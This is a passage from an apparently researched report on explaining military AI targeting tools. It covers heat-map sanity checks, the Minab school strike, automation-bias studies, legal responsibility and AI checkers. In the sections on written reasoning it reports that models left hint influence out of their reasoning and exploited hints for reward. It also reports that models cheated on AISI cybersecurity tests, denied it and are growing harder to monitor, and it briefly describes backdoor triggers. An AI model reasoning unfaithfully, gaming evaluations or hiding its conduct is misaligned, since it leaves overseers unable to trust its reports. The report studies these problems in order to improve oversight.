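| Earth bank only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.91 |

With two features, each fraction is one half. The cylinder's value is ½ × (0.55 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.91 − 0.25) = 0.58. The earth bank's value is ½ × (0.25 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.91 − 0.55) = 0.28. They add up to 0.86, which equals the rise from 0.05 to 0.91. The earth bank, which isn't part of the vehicle, accounts for about a third of that rise.

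Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because twenty features already have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. The software also has to replace each hidden feature with something, such as a gray patch or blurred ground, and the choice of replacement can change the values. Two analysts could therefore get different attributions from the same detector and image.

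A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. One DARPA team, led by Charles River Analytics, worked on a related idea. Its software systematically added or removed concepts that people could name and recorded the effect on the model. In the example, hiding the earth bank lowers the score to 0.55. If the system marks only objects that score above 0.80, it would not have marked this vehicle if either the bank or the cylinder had been missing. Both explanations are true, but the one about the cylinder would reassure an analyst, while the one about the bank would raise doubts, so displaying only one of them influences the decision.

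Anyone with access to the detector can check a counterfactual by running the edited image. But an edited image may look unlike any real photograph, and the detector may behave oddly on it.

Finally, a language model can write a reason, such as "The vehicle carries a long cylinder and stands behind an earth bank, which is typical of a protected launcher." Language models generate each piece of text based on what came before, so if the same model processes the image and writes its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning can affect the answer. A separate model that receives the image and the detector's label has no access to the detector's calculations and can only write reasons that fit the label. Gunning and Aha include a version of this among DARPA's early ideas, with a second network generating explanations without identifying the features the first had used. In Maven, language models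 process detections from image models, so an auditor needs to know which model wrote the reason and what input it received.

### Heat maps from a model that knows nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A network with random weights can't recognize anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but maps from two other popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

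In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new models on them. The models memorized the wrong labels, reaching more than 95 percent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared these models' heat maps with those of models trained on the correct labels. If the maps are alike, the method cannot be showing what connects an image to its label.

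The failed methods produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. On the tanker, such a map would trace the cylinder and wheels regardless of what the model had learned. It would look convincing because the viewer already knows that the vehicle is the interesting part.

Two methods that combine gradients with the pixel values, including integrated gradients, produced maps in which a bird from a test image remained recognizable after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. But the signs in the maps had changed, so areas that had counted in favor of the label could now count against it. A statistical comparison that included the signs revealed the damage almost immediately, but a person looking at the map could easily have missed it.

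Later work has mostly confirmed that the choice of method matters. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradient calculation unaltered, including one that estimates Shapley values, responded to random weights, and that the results depended on how researchers randomized the weights. Every method compared in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) passed the weight test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to models that locate objects in images, as a launcher detector does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the weight test on a newer type of image model.

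Passing the weight test shows only that the map depends on the model. The map could still overstate the importance of the cylinder and understate that of the earth bank. But a failure is decisive for most purposes because, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains, a map that doesn't respond to the model's weights can't help anyone find the model's faults. The test is also unusually easy to use in a military audit, since it requires the model and some images but not correct labels, which are hard to obtain in war.

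### Hints that models used and did not mention

To test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of a faithful one. Anthropic also found that models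 that had learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of hints acknowledged ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. The models acknowledged only 53.9 percent of the hints that tested whether they would defer to someone else's opinion. This is a concern for a military headquarters, where a commander's hunch might end up in the prompt and influence the answer without the model acknowledging it.

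A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Users of commercial models often can't see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided summaries instead, and that several of Anthropic's most capable models left the reasoning out by default. A military contract may give access to more of the reasoning, but an officer who sees only the final answer or a summary could miss the most informative part.

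Small differences between models' scores mean little, because judging whether a text acknowledges a hint is uncertain. Three automated methods of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They think an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text can't report everything that influenced a calculation spread across a whole network. In one experiment, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had influenced it, even if the reasoning didn't mention the hint. By this and another measure, much of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful, more than half of it for some models.

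They also generated many explanations of the same answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90 percent for one small model, but below 50 percent for two others. When the hint was in metadata, the descriptive tags attached to a question, generating more explanations hardly raised that chance.

Their distinction is reasonable, but either way, an analyst who reads one explanation isn't told what changed the answer. At Minab, the old database entry "military site" worked much like a metadata hint. If a language model had received that entry with a recent image, classified the building as a naval facility, and written only about its walls and position, a reviewer would have taken this as fresh confirmation of the entry. Running the case again without the entry would address this problem. If the answer changes to "school"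 or "unsure", the entry was decisive, even if the model's explanation didn't mention it.

### Written reasoning in late 2026

Developers' reports suggest that reasoning text has become less dependable in some of the strongest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. Google said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic has similar concerns about its most powerful models, but it has found less unfaithful reasoning in internal tests as models have improved.

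Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a model's readable reasoning can mislead. The model may settle on an answer and then produce a justification for it, which testers can detect by planting hints. It may need to generate text to reach the answer, although the words don't describe the calculation. Testers can alter the text to see whether the answer depends on it. Or the exact wording may carry information that a human reader can't see, which testers can detect by rewording the text. None of the three companies reports a complete set of these tests, so a ministry buying a model would have to ask for them or run them itself.

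Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These were mathematics problems, not targeting decisions, but the result shows that a model's two-line reason for ranking one site above another could rest on a lot of calculation that no log contains.

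Asking a model about its behavior afterwards is unreliable. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes broke the rules. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI asked the models about this, they identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI named military decision-making among the areas where such behavior could be especially harmful.

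In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that several properties oversight depends on are weakening. In the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping and reading because it can expose a bad output. If a model writes that it sees a playground but will follow the database, that is reason enough to stop. But reasoning without such a sign is weak evidence that the output is sound, and an armed force should not rely on it as the only check on a target.

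### How soldiers and civilians respond to advice

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people act on it sensibly. Horowitz and Kahn studied how people respond to AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

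People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. The researchers think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. These rates include cases where the AI's advice was correct, so they measure how willing people were to follow it, not how often it misled them.

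In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 cadets they invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed the task. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a visual guide.

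| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to follow wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not change after right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the cadets' 3.9 percent understates how often they follow the AI when it is wrong, because it is a share of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers also estimated the rates for only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. In those rounds, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

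Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The numbers of rounds cast doubt on this. The public played 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 1,580 of the easier rounds should have included it. The study counted 1,592, so it seems to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice. If so, the 45 percent figure is weak evidence of distrust.

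Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Training that only teaches people to doubt the machine could cause such a mistake.

The reason for the cadets' advantage is uncertain. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, but they also differ from the public in military training and motivation, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were also students identifying drawings of aircraft with no lives at stake, and an officer ten hours into a shift with a commander waiting may behave differently.

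The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI system made little difference. The cadets paid attention to evidence of reliability, which an armed force could provide on targeting screens by showing how often similar marks have been correct in the same terrain and weather. That figure must be accurate, though. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting the well-tested adviser more.

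### Better decisions or more agreement

Neither aircraft experiment gave participants a reason for the advice. DARPA's studies did, and Turek found that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, which is the best argument for displaying them. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti is less encouraging. As Kahn and colleagues summarize it, simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can both make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encouraged users to question the output and verify it independently.

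These findings are compatible. An explanation can expose a mistake if it points to something the user can check, such as the earth bank. If it is vague or too complicated to follow in the time available, the user may take its presence as a sign of quality. In experiments on a more active approach, people who worked through a structured review of an AI system's behavior found more of its flaws than people who assessed it without one, and more of the flaws they reported were real.

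Analysts' average accuracy can rise because they make better decisions or because they agree with the system more often. For example, analysts might review 1,000 marks, of which 900 are correct, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks accepted, of 900 | 800 | 880 |
| Wrong marks accepted, of 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Right decisions, of 1,000 | 840 | 905 |

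The analysts' overall accuracy rises from 84 to 90.5 percent, so a developer could truthfully report that explanations improved their performance. But the analysts also accept 15 more false positives, because the explanations have made them more willing to agree with the system whether it is right or wrong. Anyone testing explanations for targeting therefore has to report results for correct marks and false positives separately.

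The test also needs a comparison with worthless explanations. Adebayo's experiment suggests generating them with a randomly weighted network, whose heat maps have nothing to do with the detector's decision. If analysts accept as many marks with these maps as with the real ones, they are responding to the presence of a heat map rather than its content.

### Finding a shortcut and checking a target

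Explanations have the strongest record during development, when people have time to follow them up. Suppose developers look at heat maps for 200 images that their detector marked as launchers and notice that many highlight earth banks. Perhaps most launchers in the training data stood behind banks, so the detector learned to rely on the banks. The maps don't prove this, but the developers can test it with pictures of farm vehicles beside banks and of launchers in the open. If the detector marks the farm vehicles as launchers and misses the real launchers, they have found a fault that would put farmers at risk, and they can add better images to the training data and retrain the detector.

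A misleading heat map does limited harm here, because the developers will find in their next test that the earth banks made no difference. They also don't need every map to be right, since a pattern across 200 images is enough to suggest where to look.

DARPA's program produced a similar case involving sabotage. An attacker can tamper with a classifier's training so that a hidden trigger, such as a small colored patch, makes it give the wrong answer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that let people generate and test possible triggers. Turek reports that a person using it detected tampered classifiers better than the automated systems available in September 2020. Another team used an explanation method to check whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and to correct its answer if it wasn't. This raised accuracy on pictures of similar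 aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 percent, eliminating about one in nine errors.

Using an explanation to verify a single target in seconds is much harder, even if the explanation is perfectly faithful. The detector responded to the milk tanker's long cylinder, so a good heat map highlights it. The analyst would also expect to see a long cylinder on a launcher, so the map makes the wrong label more persuasive while correctly explaining why the software chose it. Similarly, a faithful explanation of the Minab recommendation might have been that the site was an IRGC naval building near the coast, which was the information in the old record.

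To find the mistake, the analyst needs information that the detector didn't use, such as a second image from another angle, the history of the site, or the opinion of a colleague who hasn't seen the label. Interpreting a heat map adds nothing new about the vehicle and takes time away from gathering that information. The Army's target implies 72 seconds per decision, so an analyst who spends 30 seconds on the heat map has used more than 40 percent of the time available.

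One quick use that could work is an on-screen warning when much of a score comes from the surroundings instead of the object, as with the earth bank. Marks with a warning would go to a longer review. The armed force would first have to show, on cases with known answers, that the warning catches more errors than random selection. It would also have to check what happens to marks without a warning, because analysts may come to treat its absence as approval.

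## What an explanation can settle about responsibility

Suppose an aircraft has struck the vehicle by the farm, which turned out to be a milk tanker, and killed the driver. To work out who is responsible, an investigator has to establish what the software output, which data it used, why it gave that output, and whether the people who relied on it acted reasonably.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | In the case of the tanker |
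|---|---|---|
| What did the system output, and from which data? | Logs, source images, model version | "Launcher", 91 percent, from that morning's satellite image |
| Why did it give that output? | Reruns with altered inputs, tests on similar cases, explanation methods | Without the earth bank, the score falls to 0.55 |
| Did people act reasonably? | Screen contents, warnings, known error rates, time and other checks available | The analyst confirmed after four seconds without opening the full image |

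The law judges states and people, not software, so the last row usually matters most.

### What attackers must do before a strike

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike from March 2026, treats this rule as binding customary law. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

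What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Troops under fire can check less than planners with days to study a building visible to satellites. According to Just Security, the use of years-old data at Minab is difficult to reconcile with this standard, because unclassified images showed that the site had changed. If attackers doubt whether a place such as a school has a military use, they must presume that it does not.

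A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an academic blog on international law, argues that the duty to verify targets covers the whole targeting process, including stages that use AI decision support. The duty concerns the target, so a commander can fulfill it without knowing how a model works, for example by obtaining a new image of the target. But if the commander relies on the software to verify the target, feasible precautions would surely include finding out how often the software is wrong.

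A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, and owes reparation for them, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. It must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Buying the software from a company does not transfer these obligations. The United States, however, accepts mistaken attacks based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, so evidence of the software's reliability could affect whether it acknowledges that it broke the law.

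### When a mistake becomes a crime

A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. For example, it makes intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects a crime, and negligence is not enough for a conviction. The United States is not a party to the statute, but the statute shapes many U.S. allies' understanding of the law.

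Lawyers disagree about recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. According to the Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026), the Minab strike would be a war crime if it was intentional, although recklessness "has been considered an appropriate standard". According to Just Security, a prosecution under the statute was unlikely to succeed because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, although failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. It describes the failures at Minab as so obvious that the people responsible could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk.

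Known error rates make the mental element harder to judge. If a commander approves 1,000 old records knowing that about 3 percent are wrong, the risk at any one site is small, but about 30 of the sites are probably not what the records say. The commander can argue that each strike was very likely lawful, and a prosecutor can reply that the commander knew some would hit civilians. A court that considers one attack at a time may find the commander's argument more persuasive. That argument would be weaker at the error rate of one in ten that Israeli staff reportedly found for Lavender. In both cases the evidence of what the commander knew comes from a test result, and an explanation of the model would add little.

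Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if forces under their effective control commit a crime because the commander failed to control them properly. Liability also requires that the commander knew or should have known about the crime and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Just Security describes a stricter test, in which the commander consciously disregarded clear information, but the statute reserves that test for civilian superiors.

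Even the broader test may not cover a strike that resulted from bad data or bad software. It requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and if all the subordinates made honest mistakes, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Software cannot count as the guilty subordinate because it has no criminal intent. The commander could still be guilty for deciding to attack, but the prosecutor would then have to prove the commander's own state of mind.

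American military law offers an easier route to individual accountability through Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it, but need not show intent to hit a civilian object. Just Security calls this the more realistic charge for Minab, provided that investigators can tie the failure to update the record to a specific person. To do that, they need to know who was responsible for the record and who approved it.

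### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On September 17, 2026, the three independent experts on the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, created in 2022, reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack on the school in Minab. Their report is a test case for how much investigators can establish without any account of the software.

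The mission used interviews, satellite images, videos and weapons analysis, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Its 73 interviews were for the whole report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base. They found that one missile hit the school's lower floor and another soon afterwards hit the upper floor, where children had moved. MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* reports that they attributed the strike to the United States partly because only it had Tomahawk missiles and partly because of press reports about the Pentagon's inquiry.

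The mission concluded from this evidence that the school "was the intended point of impact" and was not hit by accident during an attack on the base. Amnesty International separately found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighboring compound. Such precise hits make a stray missile unlikely, but they fit equally well with a deliberate attack on a school and with an attack on a building that planners believed was military.

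The mission therefore also had to assess what the attackers knew. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission considered the attackers reckless, rather than merely negligent, for failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target.

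The mission reached this conclusion without an official explanation of what Maven had done, because the United States had not answered its requests for information or published the Pentagon's inquiry. It didn't need that explanation to find that the building was recognizably a school and that nobody had verified the target properly. Even if investigators later learned exactly why Maven had recommended the site, that would not change the failure to verify it.

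The finding is weakest on what the people involved knew. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarizes it as a reckless failure of target verification and thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's war-crimes reasoning, although it treats it as certain that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. A building that looks like a school in satellite images is strong evidence of what planners should have known but weaker evidence of what they did know, especially if they never looked at recent images.

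Records of the warnings about old data could strengthen the mission's case. If a senior officer saw that the school's record needed an update and approved the target anyway, that officer knew of at least some risk. If the staff sincerely believed that Maven had already checked the data's age, that would count against recklessness, though perhaps not negligence. Investigators could test that claim with training materials, screen logs and the system's specification, which describe what the software did and what users had learned about it. They would not need an explanation of its inner workings to use this evidence.

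Even the information behind the strike is uncertain. According to The Straits Times, the mission's report says the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN instead blamed an outdated database entry. Both may have played a part, and the target file should show which one led planners to this building.

Investigators would also need to know whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles, which launch times and mission plans could settle. Just Security points out that programming all the missiles in advance, without human reassessment, would raise a separate concern about precautions. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, wants an inquiry to examine all available information regardless of its classification, including the munition's type and fuse setting, mission records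 and video.

The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's, and its findings are not binding. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that they could still help future court cases. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This objection concerns the council and does not address the evidence about the school.

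### When the model's inner workings would matter

An account of the model's inner workings could change the inquiry's result if someone had sabotaged the model. Suppose an enemy had planted a hidden trigger in the launcher detector, and the detector passed every test because no test image contained the trigger. An explanation method that revealed the trigger could help clear an analyst who had followed the procedures, and direct the inquiry toward whoever should have protected the training data.

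It could also matter if the system relied on something it should not have used, such as a person's ethnicity. Rerunning the case with only that detail changed would often show this. But if the system inferred ethnicity from a combination of names, addresses and phone contacts, changing one detail might not reveal it, and examining the model more closely could help.

An explanation can also give people knowledge that later makes them responsible. If developers saw heat maps highlighting earth banks, confirmed the fault and delivered the detector without a warning, they could no longer call the error at the farm unforeseeable. Their test reports and messages would be the strongest evidence against them. Article 92 would not normally apply to a company's developers, because it covers people subject to military law, so their responsibility would depend on other laws and on the contract.

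### The dispute over requiring explanations

Human Rights Watch has long warned that when machines select targets, victims may have nobody to hold responsible. The argument for requiring explainability extends this concern to software that only recommends targets. An officer who doesn't know why the software marked a vehicle may not know what to double-check. If commanders cannot predict which conditions cause the system to make errors, they cannot avoid using it in those conditions. A bereaved family also has a reasonable claim to know more than that a program gave their relative a high score. Requiring explanations before purchase would make the supplier responsible for providing them, and the supplier is best able to build them in.

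The philosopher Nathan Wood criticized the case for explainable military AI in 2024. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept much of the problem but doubt that technology alone can solve it. They point out that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. An engineer may understand a model that an officer does not. Even the engineer may be unable to follow the model's many connections, or to finish reviewing it before a retrained version replaces it. A rule that a system must be "explainable" therefore doesn't specify who has to understand it, or how quickly.

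Wood and Rebera describe an object-recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human watching the video sees that there is no weapon and takes no further action, so the human prevents the harm without knowing why the system made the mistake. Wood and Rebera conclude that armed forces should develop people's practical judgment, character and intuition, while ensuring that these people know enough about what the system does. They add that a system might correctly identify an enemy combatant and still miss a moral reason not to attack.

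Their example works because anyone watching can see whether a person is holding a weapon. If Lavender marks a man as a militant, a video of him walking down the street won't show whether he belongs to Hamas. The reviewer needs the evidence behind the score, such as whose phone it was and when it changed hands. This is a reason to require a system to show its sources, but it doesn't show that the reviewer needs an explanation of the model's internal calculations.

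Wood and Rebera also recognize that a human in the process may be unable to intervene effectively because they understand the system poorly, trust it too much or have too little time. At Minab, experienced reviewers approved the school as a target because they had accepted its label and were answering other questions. Their judgment could not help much until someone gave them a reason to question the label.

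Machines may lack moral understanding, but the absence of rules for it does not prove that they do. Wood and Rebera argue that human sensitivity to a situation cannot be turned into rules, and that machines therefore lack it. Neural networks, however, already learn from examples many skills that nobody could write down as rules. The absence of rules also makes human judgment difficult to audit. An auditor can't measure an officer's character directly, but can insert wrong targets into an exercise and count how many the officer stops.

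Wood and Rebera have the better argument about the immediate decision on a single target, since another image will usually help more than an explanation of the model. The case for requiring explanations is stronger during development, when engineers can use them to find and fix a fault, and after a strike that nobody can otherwise explain.

### Opaque people and tested weapons

Commanders already rely on judgments they cannot inspect. An analyst who identifies an object as a launcher may be unable to describe everything that led to that conclusion, and may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with it. Every human analyst has this kind of opacity, so it would be odd to reject software for it.

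The comparison with a human analyst has limits. A commander can ask an analyst follow-up questions, knows something of the analyst's record and can discipline them for carelessness. But software is easier to investigate in one respect, because an auditor can run the same model a thousand times with one detail changed, while a person who has seen the first image cannot judge the second as if it were new.

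Soldiers use missiles without understanding their guidance systems, because the missiles have passed tests. The same approach can work for a detector. If it labels 300 randomly chosen cases without an error, an auditor can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent, because a detector with a 1 percent error rate would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of labeling all 300 correctly.

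That result holds only if the system is used on cases like those in the test, which was not true of the Air Force program that failed after a change of sensor. Correctness is also harder to judge for a targeting system than for a missile, because testers can measure how far a missile landed from its aim point but may disagree about who counts as a militant.

### A plausible explanation as an excuse

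After the strike on the tanker, the commander might point to the written reason on the screen and its mention of a long cylinder and an earth bank. The text makes the decision sound considered. Under the American good-faith standard, this could help the commander argue that the belief was reasonable, even if the text had little to do with how the detector produced its score.

Just Security raises a related concern about Minab. If Maven took in the old label without checking it, the software did not create the error but may have "laundered" it by making it look like the result of confident analysis. A fluent explanation drawn from the same record could make that worse, because it would look like a second reason for the strike.

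An investigator should therefore ask what the explanation added. If it led the commander to check a second image or an independent report, that is evidence of care. If it only restated the system's output, it deserves almost no weight, particularly when the armed force had warned its officers that such explanations could be unreliable. The investigator also needs the explanation that was on the screen before the strike. An explanation produced afterwards may help engineers, but it cannot show what the commander believed at the time.

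The same record can count against a commander. If the displayed text mentioned a playground and the commander approved the strike anyway, the record would be strong evidence that they knew of the risk. Armed forces might therefore prefer not to store such text, so the unit that carried out the strike shouldn't decide whether to keep or delete it.

### People who can neither inspect nor refuse

Many people in the chain will have little control over the system. A junior analyst in a cell making 1,000 decisions an hour cannot examine the model, may not have access to the original data and may face a reprimand for holding up the list. Calling this person the "human in control" would blame someone who could have prevented very little.

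The law partly allows for this. Those who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to take precautions, but only feasible ones. Under the Rome Statute, an order can excuse a subordinate who had a legal duty to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, as long as the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to strike a building listed as a naval facility would not usually look manifestly unlawful. The analyst would still have to use whatever checks were available, and could not ignore a visible playground.

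A commander usually has more choices. Even one who cannot inspect the model can ask for its test results, order a second look or leave a doubtful target off the list. If people at headquarters have made those choices impossible by setting the pace, removing reviewers or requiring everyone to use the system, much of the responsibility moves to them. Lawfare argues that the Minab inquiry should consider whether Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm teams helped make the strike possible. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) argues that spreading responsibility across many people is itself a risk factor.

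Before a strike, an auditor can check whether analysts and commanders have real power to refuse a target. The records should show how often they put a target on hold, how long each delay lasted and what happened to the person who caused it.

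## Using AI to check AI

Analysts who have only seconds to review each target could use help finding mistakes. Palantir says it has built AI to help find them. Whether such a tool makes a target list safer depends on how often it is wrong and whether it is wrong about the same targets as the software and people it checks.

### The checks Palantir added after Minab

Hindustan Times reports that an unnamed source in Bloomberg's September investigation said Palantir built tools after the Minab strike to "re-review underlying intelligence". The tools look for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, confirmed to CBS News that the company had built "additional AI that actually double checks more of the work", according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. He said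 this work was outside the process that Palantir owns. He also said that Bloomberg's report was wrong, that human error probably caused the strike, and that people should wait for the final inquiry.

The company has said publicly that the tools exist, but these accounts give no error rates. They also leave unclear whether the checker uses a different model from the rest of Maven, whether it examines every target or only those a user selects, and whether a user can dismiss its warnings.

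The largest gap is in the data the new checker reads. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school was in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. If the checker had read only that database, it could have found that the record was old, but might have found nothing that contradicted the label "military site".

Sankar also said that one person can now do in four hours what once took 50 people two weeks. If those people worked ten eight-hour days, the work has fallen from 4,000 hours to four. It also means there are 49 fewer people who could notice a mistake. Palantir has a commercial interest in the subject, too. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described a focus on civilian protection as the company's new selling point.

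### What software checks well

The simplest checks apply fixed rules. Within seconds, a program can compare the date of every record with a cutoff, applying the same test to each. It can also find two entries that place a barracks and a clinic at the same coordinates. An auditor who repeats such a check should get the same result.

Notes in ordinary language are harder to search. One analyst may write "playground", another "murals on the south wall" and a third "kids outside at noon". A keyword search finds only the words someone thought to include, but a language model can recognize that all three notes suggest a school. If the model returns each note's number and exact wording, a person can quickly confirm that it didn't invent them.

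Software can also compare every target with an independent map. Unlike a search of the target files, this can reveal a school that isn't recorded in them.

Rerunning old cases and comparing the results case by case shows what an update has changed. Say an armed force keeps 500 images with known answers, and the old detector gets 40 of them wrong while the new one gets 42 wrong. The totals would be this close even if the new version had corrected 20 of the old mistakes and made 22 new ones, perhaps all in one province.

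A program can also check for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the data or in how the system responds to it. If a detector normally marks 12 vehicles per 1,000 images, it should mark about 120 in 10,000. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about 11, so 160 marks in a week's 10,000 images would be a clear warning. The enemy may have moved more vehicles into the area, or snow may be causing false detections. Either would raise the count, so somebody has to look at a sample of the images to find the cause.

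### Five errors left, or thirty

A hypothetical list of 1,000 targets includes 50 that are wrong. A checker catches 90 percent of the wrong targets and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the rest. The second column of figures shows the same checker if it shares many of the first system's mistakes and catches only 40 percent of the wrong targets.

| | Catches 90% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets flagged, of 50 | 45 | 20 |
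| Correct targets flagged, of 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Total flags | 140 | 115 |
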